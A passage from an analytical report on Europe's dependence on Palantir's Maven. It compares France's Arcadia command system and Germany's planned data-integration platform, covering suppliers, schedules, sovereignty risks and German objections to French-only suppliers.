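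The November case therefore does not prove that Washington or SpaceX punished Ukraine. But a fault would have hurt Ukraine's forces as much as a deliberate order, and they could not inspect or fix the network. They also had no adequate replacement. Ukraine is developing its own satellites, but its officials admit that these will not come close to replacing SpaceX's, according to Altman.

Starshield is an imperfect comparison for Maven, because its traffic passes continuously through SpaceX's satellites, while NATO runs Maven on its own servers. A command program in a supplier's cloud would be more like Starshield. But even a program on local servers needs data, some of which arrives over American satellites or from American intelligence. In October, American officials threatened to stop giving Ukraine intelligence about Russian missile launches, The Straits Times reported. A European army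 that replaced Palantir with a European company would still depend on American satellites and intelligence.

### Palantir's replies

Nine days after the October cap began, Palantir said that NATO's Maven has no "kill switch", according to Gray's *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (2026). Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) reports that Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, said the American government could not switch it off either. In November the company added that neither it nor any third party could access a customer's data without the customer's instruction or lock a customer out of a locally run copy, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor*.

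The promise about locally run copies resolves the concern about a sudden shutdown if the copy needs no outside licence check or remote AI model. A customer can test this by disconnecting the system from the internet for a month. For customers who use a cloud, the promise does not cover the company that runs the servers.

Palantir's promise about data partly addresses the worry about its engineers and the CLOUD Act. If the company cannot access a local copy, it has no data from it to hand over. But a customer's request for remote support counts as an instruction, and how much the engineers can see depends on the account they receive. The army has to check this in its own access logs.

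Neither promise covers future updates, export licences, the withdrawal of engineers or the cost of moving the data model elsewhere. Washington could put pressure on a European army without a kill switch by stopping the updates and letting the software age. The Starshield limit also shows how much harm a supplier can do without a shutdown. Musk had pledged in March 2025 never to disconnect Ukraine from Starlink, and a speed cap disconnects only the terminals that move too fast.

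Palantir also argues that if debates about sovereignty delay proven software, Europe "could be insufficiently prepared for current threats". Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has called it reckless of European officials to abandon American technology, according to *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026). The company profits if governments agree, but waiting has a real drawback, because NATO's commanders see no European equal to Maven yet. Germany, which has left Palantir off its shortlist, accepts that drawback until its own system is ready. Buying Maven in the meantime would fill the gap sooner, but each new feed and application would make Maven more expensive to leave.

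The table sets each source of dependence beside its main protection.

| Source of dependence | What the supplier or its government could do | How soon it hurts | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates and source code | Withhold updates or send a harmful one | Months if withheld; at once if harmful | Escrow, trained programmers, tests before installation |
| Hosting | Suspend the service | Minutes | Own servers at several sites, offline licence |
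| Engineers' access | Copy data, change settings or leave | At once for data; weeks or months after leaving | Own staff, temporary accounts, recorded sessions |
| Data model and formats | Raise prices | At contract renewal | Full export in a documented format, tested yearly |
| AI models | Withdraw or change a model | At once if remote; gradually if local | Local copies and a tested substitute |
| Export rules | Revoke the licence for updates and support | Months, while the local copy ages | Government assurances or parts from elsewhere |
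| Legal orders for data | Compel disclosure, perhaps in secret | At once, perhaps unnoticed | Local hosting without outside accounts, customer-held keys |

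## Arcadia, the French system, and the firms behind it

The French government hopes to escape dependence on an American supplier by directing Arcadia's design itself and buying the parts from several companies. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French Army, called Arcadia "our response to Maven" at a briefing in early June 2026, Ruitenberg reported. The armed forces want Arcadia to do the same job as Maven and have tried early versions in exercises, but it is not yet in service. Nearly all public information about it comes from people building, buying or hoping to sell it.

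### What Arcadia consists of

Arcadia has several layers, and companies can compete for each of them. French officers' public statements point to at least four, though the DGA may divide its contracts differently:

- servers in the field, and the links between them
- a data layer that stores reports in a common data model, building on an older French programme called Artemis
- AI models that recognise objects in images or summarise text
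- the map and planning applications that staff use

In May a senior defence-innovation official told The Wald Brief that France had "some layers", such as generative AI, tactical mapping and data fusion. A military engineer admitted to the same newsletter that Artemis did not yet designate targets, a function that accounts for much of Maven's reputation. Arcadia may have gained that function since. In June Justel described the network and the terms for suppliers but did not cover targeting.

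### A network without a centre

Justel said that Arcadia would be "highly decentralized", according to *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a repost of Ruitenberg's June article by UNDEF, an Argentine defence university. Command posts would connect to a mesh of servers in the field, in which each server can reach the others by several routes, so no post would rely on a distant central cloud. If an attack destroyed part of the network or cut it off, the rest would keep working. The army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more.

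Suppose six command posts share a picture, and any single link fails 10% of the time. If each post has one link to a central server, each loses the shared picture 10% of the time, and a missile that hits the centre cuts off all six. If each post has a link to every other post, it is isolated only when all five of its links fail at once:

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001 = 0.001\%$$

This assumes that links fail independently. Jamming would often block every link around a post at once, so the real gain is smaller. An isolated post would still have the data on its nearest server.

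A mesh also creates problems that a central server avoids. When an isolated post reconnects, the software has to merge two different versions of the battlefield picture, and before then two posts may have directed guns at the same vehicle. The software is also more likely to count a sighting twice, because one drone report can reach a post by two routes. An enemy who overruns a command post may capture a server that holds secret data.

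Other French military statements support the claim that decentralisation is the aim. In April, General Benoît Desmeulles, commander of the 1st Army Corps, promised "a true distributed working capability" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven*), although he may have meant that staff, more than data, would be spread across several places. The navy's strategy, published in its magazine, Cols bleus (2025), calls for sharing data across the whole fleet, with security rules attached to the data themselves.

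None of this shows that the mesh works under attack. Justel spoke in the future tense, and neither general cited a trial in which someone deliberately cut the network. The contrast with Maven is also weaker than Justel implied, because NATO runs its copy on its own servers rather than in Palantir's cloud.

### Artemis, the programme underneath

The DGA launched Artemis in 2017, after Palantir's intelligence software had proved effective in Afghanistan, according to The Wald Brief. The agency wanted to give French military intelligence a comparable platform. In 2019 the project went to Athea, a joint venture of the IT company Atos and the defence-electronics company Thales.

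The first order for building the platform followed on 24 June 2022, according to the DGA's *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022). The project's full name translates roughly as "architecture for the mass processing and exploitation of multi-source information and artificial intelligence". ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that the 2022 award began the project's third phase, which is why some accounts date Artemis from 2022 and others from 2017.

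The early phases went badly. In 2021 a French lawmaker called the project "unworkable and unsuitable", and by 2024 it had cost more than €120 million by several estimates, The Wald Brief reported. The ministry considered cancelling it, but military intelligence technicians argued that no credible alternative existed, so the ministry returned the project to the DGA's control and told Thales, which kept the contract, to speed up. In 2025 the armed forces abandoned SIA C2, another data project, led by Thales and the IT company Sopra Steria, and bought the Danish program SitaWare instead.

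"Today, Artemis works," an officer who had supervised it told the newsletter in May 2026. The newsletter thought Artemis still looked more like a place to consolidate data than an equivalent of Maven. Its account of who caused the trouble relies on unnamed officers who are plainly angry with Thales, so that part deserves some caution. The delay is clear from the dates alone. The first order for the platform came five years after the launch, and almost four more years passed before an officer said it worked.

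Artemis still gives Arcadia a useful start. In its strategy, the navy names Artemis's architecture as one basis for the fleet's data systems. If the army and navy describe ships, vehicles and units the same way, Arcadia's developers will have fewer data feeds to convert.

### Berthier, the army's language model

The army has also developed Berthier, a language model for staff officers that is named after Napoleon's chief of staff. Justel said it summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps officers draft possible courses of action, while commanders make the decisions.

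AzerNEWS's *France is testing non-US AI for military planning* says that Arcadia is built on Berthier. This probably overstates the link. Ruitenberg, who reported Justel's briefing in more detail, describes Berthier only as part of the army's wider work on AI for command. A language model is also a poor foundation for data fusion, because deciding whether a radar and a drone have seen the same vehicle depends on positions, times and error sizes. Berthier is more likely an assistant that works on Arcadia's data and that the army could replace without rebuilding the rest of the system.

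The French defence ministry already runs language models on GenIAI, a platform on a secure internal network that offers translation, summaries and administrative help. GenIAI has reached more than 100,000 users, according to *France’s Military AI Ambitions* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. This is good evidence that the ministry can host such models itself, but we can infer little from it about how Berthier would perform in a command post under fire, where a wrong summary could get people killed.

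### Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus

Ruitenberg reports that Justel named Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus as industrial partners, but does not report how they would divide the work. Their other defence work suggests what each could supply.

Mistral AI is the best-known French developer of language models. The defence ministry uses its partnership with Mistral to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and control Pendragon, a planned combat unit of robots, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), which draws on an interview with a technical director at the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD. In Arcadia, Mistral's models could handle written reports and staff officers' questions.

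Safran.AI was called Preligens until the engine maker Safran bought it in 2024. It specialises in geospatial AI, which analyses satellite and other images of the ground, and this fits the image-recognition step.

Thales knows the data layer best because it has worked on Artemis since the Athea years. It also has the most to lose from a new competition.

Airbus has won two French contracts that are separate from Arcadia but show what the company could contribute to it. In December 2025 it announced a DGA contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to weapons and information systems, starting with the Spationav coastal surveillance network (Rozouvan, *Airbus to roll out AI across French Armed Forces information systems*). In September 2026 it won PARACOM, a 25-year contract for gateways that secure data passing between classified and unprotected military networks (Boero, 2026, *Airbus va sécuriser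 les données de l'armée française*). A command system that takes in both secret intelligence and ordinary drone video needs such gateways.

The French effort also relies on American hardware. Hewlett-Packard designed Asgard, the supercomputer that the defence ministry has used for AI since September 2025, and Nvidia supplies its chips, according to RSIS. The French fully control how Asgard operates, and an American export ban would not switch it off but would make it much harder to replace or expand. The ministry acknowledges this dependence and wants Europe to build advanced hardware in the long run. For now, "sovereign" in the French usage means control of the software and data.

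### How the DGA plans to buy it

Justel wants to end the French habit in which "we give a manufacturer the system and then everything goes via them". Instead, any company could connect its product and everyone could share the data, with no exclusive owner. Lahousse, the DGA's deputy head, confirmed in November that Arcadia would have several suppliers, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

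A system with several suppliers isn't necessarily open. If one company supplies the data layer and keeps the details of its data model secret, another company's image-recognition program cannot deliver its results without the first company's help. To get what Justel describes, the DGA would have to publish the interfaces between layers and secure the state's right to the data model. It would also help to replace a component occasionally to prove that it can be done.

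According to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026), Thales intends to bid for every layer and built its own rival to Maven in five months. That is very fast compared with the nine years since Artemis was launched. Thales may have reused what it learned from Artemis, or the product may still be closer to a demonstration than a command system. If Thales won most of the layers, the DGA would have a well-integrated system sooner, but it would also have something close to the single-manufacturer arrangement that Justel wants to leave behind.

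The armed forces are keen to open the programme to competition, La Lettre reports, and it names two rivals to Thales:

- **Systematic**, a Danish company, makes SitaWare, the program that replaced SIA C2. The French armed forces have therefore already chosen it once over a project that Thales helped to lead.
- **ChapsVision**, the French firm that is replacing Palantir at the DGSI, makes ArgonOS, a platform that handles text, images, video and audio, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS*. ChapsVision beat both Thales and Atos for the first part of the DGSI contract in 2024, The Wald Brief reported.

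Neither rival is certain to do well. ArgonOS helps analysts investigate people and networks, but a corps headquarters also needs to track moving units and direct fire. SitaWare is proven command software, but choosing a Danish company for the central layer would be awkward because French ministers promote the programme as sovereign. That choice would also be the clearest sign to other countries that Arcadia is open to foreign firms.

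Vautrin, the armed forces minister, has declared defence AI an essential security interest of France, according to AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, a repost of a ministry text. Under the declaration, the ministry must be sovereign in designing and running its systems and must control its dependencies. EU treaty law lets governments depart from ordinary procurement rules to protect essential security interests, at least for military equipment, so the declaration could also make it easier for Paris to favour French bidders.

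### What it might cost

La Lettre describes Arcadia as a multi-billion-euro programme, but its summary gives no breakdown or timeframe. Even €2 billion would be about 17 times what Artemis had cost by 2024. Spread over ten years, that would be €200 million a year, or about 15% of the €1.3 billion that France's defence digital commissariat spends annually on purchases (La Lettre, *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés*, 2026). The commissariat developed the idea of a French alternative to Maven with the army and the general staff.

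Without EU money, French taxpayers will pay for Arcadia unless a partner country joins. In June Vautrin asked the Senate for an extra €36 billion for the armed forces up to 2030. The opening speech included sums for munitions, drones, air defence and several other items, but none for Arcadia.

### Three exercises and few results

Justel said in June that the army had tested Arcadia in Dacian Fall, an exercise in Romania in autumn 2025, and in Orion 26 in France. Romania is a demanding place to test such a system because France leads a NATO battlegroup there and has to work with allied units far from its own networks. The army has not described what Arcadia did in Dacian Fall, and no other details of that test are public.

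The exercise Orion 26 ran from October 2025 to the end of April 2026, with live activity from early February. In its scenario, a hostile country invaded a NATO member and allied forces counter-attacked. According to Ebbutt's *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise ‘Orion 26’*, the main part on land tested new technology and new command methods at the 1st Army Corps and the 1st Division. Computers simulated part of the battle, which lets a headquarters practise with far more units than an army could put in the field.

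The closest thing to a published result comes from Desmeulles, whose corps took part in Orion. In April, while Orion was still under way, Desmeulles reported "very, very good" results from putting data at the centre of the corps' work, and said it still had a little way to go before it was practically perfect. This is a commander's impression of a way of working, without an error rate, a figure for time saved or a comparison with Maven or SitaWare.

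NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) followed in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026, according to Rommen's *NATO drills*. Engineers use it to test whether different countries' systems can exchange data, and Justel said beforehand that Arcadia would follow NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards. Again, only the fact that the test took place is public. To be useful, published results would need to show which allied systems Arcadia exchanged data with, which messages failed, and whether a German or Polish headquarters saw the same units on its map as the French did.

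### Mid-2027 or the end of 2027?

Lahousse's date of mid-2027 probably refers to a version fit for the field, and Lausson's date of the end of 2027 at the earliest to entry into service. A third date supports this reading. General Desmeulles said in April that a sovereign equivalent of Maven, almost certainly Arcadia, could be available within months and would be ready for exercises in September 2027.

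These dates fit a normal sequence, though no official has set it out publicly: the DGA would deliver a usable version by the middle of 2027, large formations would exercise with it in September, and the armed forces would declare it in service once they had corrected the faults they found. A country that wanted to rely on Arcadia in operations should therefore plan on the end of 2027 and treat the mid-2027 version as a first one to try.

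Even that schedule is tight. The DGA does not appear to have announced any of its first contracts by 5 December, and a contract signed in the last week of December would leave about six months before the first delivery. Six months is realistic only because the army has prototypes and Artemis already exists. A legal challenge from a losing bidder could use up much of that time. The history of Artemis is also a reason to expect some delay, though the DGA now has a working data platform to start from, which it lacked in 2017.

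### The French government's case

Armed forces minister Vautrin told a senator on 2 June that "the ministry will never be a client of Palantir," according to the summary record in the Sénat's *Programmation militaire pour les années 2024 à 2030* (2026). Vautrin added that the ministry was working with Arcadia for sovereign command and rejected Maven. The pledge covers the armed forces ministry, but French officers posted to NATO headquarters will still find Maven there.

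Justel raised a more practical objection two days later. The general said that NATO's Maven is not the version American forces use, and that it has different databases and functions and "certainly not the same performance". Justel gave no measurements and, as a French general promoting a rival product, isn't a neutral judge. But the objection matters to any buyer, because the figures that made Maven famous come from American units using the American version.

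Justel also reported European partners as saying that they had "kind of gone with Maven because there's no choice" and would switch if Europeans built an alternative. Justel said several countries had expressed interest in Arcadia, but named none that had promised to buy it. France has held demonstrations for NATO. Britain is working on a similar system and may be as much a competitor as a customer. A French colonel at the same briefing said the British had a well-developed concept but lacked some of the technology.

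In October, the chief of the defence staff said that the ability to control data would be central to sovereignty, Boursorama reported. The French press had heard a similar message at the September presentation, and Lausson's headline quotes the view that France must refuse to depend on American solutions. This argument is about who controls the system in a crisis, so Arcadia could satisfy it even if it were slower or less capable than Maven.

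Colonel Bruno de San Nicola, a French national expert at NATO, wrote in December 2025 that Maven and Artemis were complementary, since Maven offered a proven capability now and Artemis offered the technological autonomy that Europe would need later. Palantir says it would welcome connecting Maven to Arcadia. If the two systems exchanged data reliably, France could run Arcadia at home while NATO's headquarters kept Maven.

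For allies, the most revealing part of Vautrin's Senate speech was a general passage on dependence, in which the minister said that France would replace American equipment with European "or even French" equipment, and that cooperation meant turning dependence into interdependence. Interdependence with Germany would require German companies to supply parts of Arcadia that France could not easily replace. Of the four partners that Justel named, three are French and the fourth is Airbus.

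## Germany's own platform and the firms competing for it

Germany is still choosing software to merge the Bundeswehr's separate databases and analyse battlefield reports with AI. The German notes that Politico reported in September call this planned national system a data-integration platform. The candidates are mostly German companies and do not include Palantir.

### Why Daum ruled out Palantir

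Vice Admiral Daum told Handelsblatt in April 2026 that he did not see contracts for Palantir "happening at all at the moment" (Burger, 2026, *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*). He said the Bundeswehr was interested in what the software could do for its own database. The obstacle was that industry staff would need access to that database.

Daum therefore objected to the way Palantir's software is run, not to its performance. Germany already uses analysis that NATO and some allies produce with Maven, Digital Today reported, but Daum was worried that outside staff, particularly Palantir's, help to operate Maven. Germany can read Maven's results without revealing anything from its own database, but connecting the database to Maven might expose that data.

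Palantir replied that customers can install and operate its software without Palantir employees on site, according to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech*. This would meet Daum's objection if the Bundeswehr could also handle repairs and updates without giving Palantir's engineers remote access. But by September the Bundeswehr was citing a broader reason for excluding Maven, sovereignty, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative*, a news-agency report on a second Handelsblatt interview. Local installation cannot remove that concern, because Washington could still block updates.

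Daum's rule about industry staff may be harder to follow with a German supplier than with Palantir. A new product usually needs more help from its makers in the first year than one that tens of thousands of soldiers already use. If the Bundeswehr buys a new product and keeps the company's engineers out of the database, its own technicians will have to find and fix many of the early faults.

Daum ruled out Palantir only "at the moment", so the Bundeswehr could still turn to Maven if its own project failed.

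### A prototype in 2027, full service in 2028

In September the Bundeswehr was conducting a market survey of 30 companies' offers, in which a public buyer asks what companies can supply before it invites bids, with no obligation to buy. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected a complete alternative to Palantir to be in operation by the middle of 2028, Unternehmen-Heute reported. The DGA plans to have a version of Arcadia ready for the field about a year earlier.

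The prototype should be the easier part, because several candidates already sell working software that could be running on a test server with invented data within weeks. The Bundeswehr would then have about a year to connect its real data feeds, agree on a data model, obtain security clearance for secret material and train its staff. France needed almost nine years to get Artemis working, and although Germany can start with more mature products, a year is still very short.

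Daum has not named a price and said only that costs should stay within realistic limits. For comparison, Unternehmen-Heute reports that the Pentagon's Maven contract was worth $480 million when it began in 2024 and has since been raised to almost $1.3 billion up to 2029, or about $260 million a year over five years. Germany has far fewer soldiers to equip, but much of the cost comes from building the data model and converting the feeds, which does not shrink in proportion to the number of users.

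### One procurement or several?

Press reports have described three groups of candidates in eight months.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Bundeswehr wants | A private cloud for data processing and AI, with software that merges databases | Software that analyses battlefield data in real time | A data-integration platform |
| Candidates | Almato, Orcrist and ChapsVision | 30 offers, mostly German | A handful, unnamed |
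| Next steps | Tests in summer, contract by the end of 2026 | Prototype by mid-2027, full service by mid-2028 | Deployment from 2027 |

The order of events suggests two projects. The Bundeswehr had three finalists in April but was surveying 30 offers in September, and a buyer normally surveys the market before picking finalists. The descriptions also differ. A private cloud is a set of servers and basic software that only one organisation uses, and the Bundeswehr could run another company's battlefield software on it.

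Other details suggest that both efforts were part of a single search that changed along the way. Daum discussed both with the same newspaper and excluded Palantir from both. ChapsVision appears in both lists, and merging databases is the basic task of any data-integration platform. The Bundeswehr may have tested its three finalists over the summer, found none sufficient and widened its search. The September reports mention neither the tests nor the contract due by the end of the year.

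Public reports do not show how the April project, September's 30 offers and November's shortlist are related. The shortlist probably came from the 30 offers, since both are linked to a first deployment in 2027. The April project could be a separate purchase of the underlying layer or an earlier stage of the same search.

If the projects are separate, the Bundeswehr could award the cloud contract this month, before choosing its battlefield software. The winner's program for merging databases might then set the data model that every later supplier would have to follow.

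Several related purchases do have contracts or plans. *Internet Reconnaissance* (2026), from the German defence news site hartpunkt, reports that BWI, an IT company wholly owned by the German state, is to spend about €50 million on an AI tool that collects and analyses public information from the internet. Helsing is supplying software for a "combat cloud", a network through which aircraft and drones share data. Stan's *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (2026) reported in June that Germany had kept that project when the joint fighter failed and planned to spend €580 million on it.

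Germany also wants to further develop Delta, Ukraine's battlefield system, with Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026). Unlike the German candidates, Delta has been used for years in a large war. It could complement the data-integration platform by giving units a shared map, or compete with it. The shortlist is secret, so Delta may be on it.

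### Helsing's Clarity

Helsing presented Clarity in Berlin on 11 November 2026, six days before Reuters reported on the shortlist. The timing is consistent with a bid for the German contract, but neither Helsing nor the Bundeswehr has confirmed that Clarity is a candidate. Helsing could also take part through Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors that works with Helsing and was among the companies in the September survey.

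Clarity covers most of the chain from a sensor's report to a weapon. According to *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026), it takes in sensor feeds, public sources, written reports and data from a unit's existing systems. It links these sources, searches them for military forces and positions, and shows the results to an operator. If the operator selects a target, Clarity prepares the information the weapon needs.

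Hundreds of AI agents do this work, sharing one ontology and one store of evidence. Helsing trained the models on real operational and artificial data and in simulations. Its chief technology officer, Robert Fink, helped build Palantir, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor*, so the company knows its rival's approach well.

Helsing says that Clarity proposes a target only when independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms the assessment. The operator must also approve every transfer of data to a weapon. Much depends on whether the sources really are independent. Suppose each of two sources mistakes an ordinary truck for a missile launcher one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same truck one time in a hundred. Now suppose that in a fifth of cases the second report is only a copy of the first. The rate of false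 agreement becomes:

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.028 = 2.8\%$$

Hidden copies have almost tripled the number of false alarms that pass the test. With hundreds of agents writing to the same store of evidence, Clarity would need to record the origin of every statement, including the agents' own. According to Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, Fink said the platform offers traceability. A buyer could test this by feeding it the same report through several routes.

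Clarity also records each decision with the name of the person who made it, which would help investigators after a mistaken strike. But Linnemann points out that the record leaves open how much responsibility falls on the operator. An officer with a minute to check a conclusion assembled by hundreds of agents can confirm it without examining much of the evidence, and the log would still show only the officer's name.

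Clarity is close to what the Bundeswehr has asked for on sovereignty. Helsing develops it in Europe, and it runs on the customer's own servers. It implements NATO standards and follows the modular open systems approach, in which parts connect through open interfaces so that a buyer can replace one without rebuilding the rest.

In November Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code of MissionOSBw, the software at the core of the combat-cloud project, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). If Germany bought Clarity on the same terms, and the contract also covered the ontology, it would be much better protected against losing its supplier than most software customers are.

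Helsing has a conflict of interest. It makes attack drones, and its Clarity software gives units information about suitable weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026). Helsing says Clarity can connect to weapons from any manufacturer, but the Bundeswehr would still want to check that the software does not favour Helsing's drones when a howitzer would do the job better or more cheaply.

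Helsing is only partly European-owned. According to its fact sheet, the company was founded in Munich in 2021, and its investors include the Swedish arms maker Saab and the European investment firm Prima Materia, as well as the American venture-capital firms General Catalyst, Accel and Lightspeed. American shareholders do not by themselves bring a German product under American export rules, but they have worried Berlin before. Defence Minister Pistorius raised concerns about Peter Thiel's stake in the German drone maker Stark Defence, and the ministry approved a contract only after assurances that Thiel would have no control over the company's management or operations, Digital Today reported.

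Nearly everything known about Clarity comes from Helsing, which has not disclosed whether any armed force uses it or when it will enter service. An earlier Helsing product, Altra, already links reconnaissance to strikes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Helsing agreed in September 2025 to combine Altra with command software from Systematic, the Danish maker of SitaWare. The partnership suggests that Helsing is strongest at finding and attacking targets, and that a headquarters would still need another company's software to plan operations and direct its forces.

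### Almato, Orcrist and ChapsVision

**Almato**, from Stuttgart, belongs to the German IT company Datagroup. Its main product, Bardioc, is a semantic data platform, which records what each piece of data means and how it relates to other data. A program can then treat "vehicle" in one database and "Kfz" in another as the same kind of thing. Bardioc is therefore better suited to merging databases, the task in the April project, than to finding tanks in drone video.

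In a sales brochure, Almato's chief operating officer, Stefan Dreher, presents the company's software as a sovereign alternative to Palantir that customers can use immediately, and blames delay on decision-makers. However, installing a platform is much quicker than connecting an army's databases to it. The brochure also calls for "national champions" and argues that German security agencies can no longer justify software from foreign manufacturers under the influence of foreign governments. That argument would exclude a French rival as well as an American one.

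**Orcrist** is a Berlin startup, and the April reports give no details of its product or customers. A small company can adapt its software quickly to what one large customer wants. It is also more likely to go bankrupt or be bought by a foreign company during the decades an army may use its system. The Bundeswehr could accept that risk if it obtained the source code and had programmers who could work with it.

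**ChapsVision**, from Paris, is one of the few foreign bidders. It has the best-documented customer of the three firms, France's domestic intelligence service, which has chosen it to replace Palantir. Its ArgonOS platform is suited to merging databases, but the French contract is weak evidence of how it would perform in a wartime headquarters.

The Bundeswehr's interest in ChapsVision shows that Berlin does not reject French software as such. If Germany bought the company's ArgonOS directly, it could set its own terms for the code, the data model and the updates. ChapsVision is also a possible supplier for Arcadia, so the French and German armies could use the same company's product in separate national systems.

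### Rheinmetall's platform

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, may also be a contender with the infrastructure-monitoring platform it is developing with Deutsche Telekom. It already runs a preliminary version for the Bundeswehr, which gives it experience with the military's systems that a newcomer lacks. But monitoring fixed sites is simpler than tracking an enemy's moving forces, and no public information connects the platform to the shortlist.

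### What does 80% mean?

The shortlisted systems would not match Palantir's capabilities but would be good enough, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in November, according to The Jerusalem Post. The person added that the systems would protect Germany's sovereignty over its data and should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year.

The 80% figure refers to Germany's needs, not to everything Maven does. Those needs could be much smaller, so a product with half of Maven's functions might still meet 80% of the Bundeswehr's requirements. The figure is also a forecast from one anonymous person, who may have an interest in defending the decision to do without Palantir, and Reuters did not report any test behind it.

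Even if the number is a share of Germany's needs, it doesn't show which needs a system meets. Suppose a product meets 40 of the Bundeswehr's 50 requirements, or 80%. Soldiers could start using it if the missing ten are convenient extras, but it would be useless for most operations if one of them is clearance to handle secret data.

Another possibility is that the software would handle 80% of the data correctly. A report has to pass through several steps, and losses add up. If the software correctly converted, matched, labelled and forwarded 80% of reports at each of those four steps, the share that came through without an error would be:

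$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

The person probably meant something looser, perhaps that the systems would do most of the job soon and the rest later.

The deadline is also unclear. It could be November 2027, a year after the Reuters report, or around the middle of 2028, a year after Daum's prototype. Daum expects a complete alternative to Palantir around that later date, but the two forecasts would agree only if "complete" means that the whole Bundeswehr has the software, not that the software does everything the Bundeswehr wants.

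Almato and ChapsVision would probably have to add much of the process that turns a report into an order to fire. Clarity has that process but may need planning tools from another supplier. The Dutch government expects to combine several European providers because of such gaps. Its arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that European knowledge of AI was "very fragmented, and that is the problem". Germany could also combine products, but it would then have to make them share a data model, which is the hardest part of the work.

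American forces have used Maven in a major war. A German system, whichever products it combined, would start without having handled a comparable load. Exercises can reveal some faults, but others may appear only when thousands of people use the system at once and an enemy is jamming its links.

For Germany, though, the relevant alternative to an 80% solution may be what the Bundeswehr has now. *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger et al., 2026), a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Merz's party, finds considerable gaps in the Bundeswehr's capabilities on the digital battlefield. An incomplete system could close some of them from 2027. The most damaging omission would be a reliable connection to NATO's Maven, because German troops would fight under NATO command and, without that connection, staff would have to copy information between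 the two systems by hand.

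## Berlin's argument that Arcadia would replace one dependence with another

In notes that Politico reported in September 2026, German officials objected to Arcadia's suppliers, not its performance. According to TNW, which relayed the article, they wrote that Arcadia's data and technology come exclusively from French defence companies, listing Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. They wrote that work with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build the Bundeswehr's own data-integration platform. They also accepted that Germany would have to exchange information with the French system so that its own platform could work alongside it.

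These positions are compatible, because Germany can exchange data with Arcadia without using it to command its own troops. But cooperation could still harm the national project. Both systems would probably need the same scarce German specialists, and if Germany helped pay for Arcadia, members of parliament might ask why it was also paying for a second system.

### The standing of the notes

The names and ranks of those who wrote the notes are not public, and it is unclear who received the notes or whether any minister approved them. TNW quotes only a few sentences. It paraphrases the central idea, that Germany would exchange reliance on an American company for reliance on a French one, so the wording may be the journalists' own.

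No result of the September talks between Merz and Pistorius has become public. Berlin has since continued the search for its own software, as the officials advised. But it had begun looking months before the notes appeared and might have continued without them.

The reported extracts leave gaps in the reasoning. With the gaps filled in, the argument has four steps:

1. Only French companies supply Arcadia's technology.
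2. An army that adopted Arcadia would therefore depend on those companies, and on the French government, which can give them orders.
3. That dependence would be about as bad as dependence on Palantir and Washington.
4. A German platform would avoid it.

### Is Airbus French?

The officials listed the same four partners that General Justel named to reporters in June, and may have taken the names from the press rather than from the DGA.

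Airbus is only partly French. Its head office is in Toulouse, but it is registered in the Netherlands. The French and German states each own just under 11% of it, and Spain owns about 4%. Its defence and space division is based in Taufkirchen, near Munich. In the dispute over the joint fighter, Berlin backed Airbus against France's Dassault.

Still, the German government's 11% stake does not entitle it to any source code. If Airbus's French staff write their part of Arcadia in France, under a DGA contract and French secrecy rules, their colleagues in Taufkirchen may never see it. So the officials may be right about the work on Arcadia, even though they were wrong about Airbus. The DGA could change that by placing some of the work in Bavaria.

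The claim about data is harder to understand. A German version of Arcadia would run on reports from German drones, radars and patrols, which no French company would supply. The officials may have meant the images and texts that developers use to train the AI models, or the data model. Either would be a reasonable worry. Models trained mainly on French images might miss equipment that looks different through a German sensor, and a French data model would reflect how French staffs work.

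The list is also provisional, because Systematic or another foreign company could still win a central part.

Some of the technology Arcadia runs on may not be European. According to an inquiry report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the French state depends on the American companies Microsoft, Oracle and VMware for its supporting software. Oracle's products manage databases, and VMware's let one physical server do the work of several. If Arcadia used either, Germany would depend on American companies as well as on France. The report does not cover Arcadia, whose supporting software is not public, so a German buyer would have to ask for a full list of components.

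### What changes when the supplier is French

Switching from an American to a French supplier mainly changes which government has legal power over the software. Most of the technical sources of a supplier's power stay the same, as the table shows for an army that has negotiated no special protection.

| Source of dependence | American supplier | French supplier | German supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
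| Legal orders for data | American courts and agencies | French courts and agencies, within EU limits | German courts and agencies |
| Export licence for updates | Washington can revoke it | Paris can revoke it | Not needed inside Germany |
| No access to source code | Remains | Remains | Remains |
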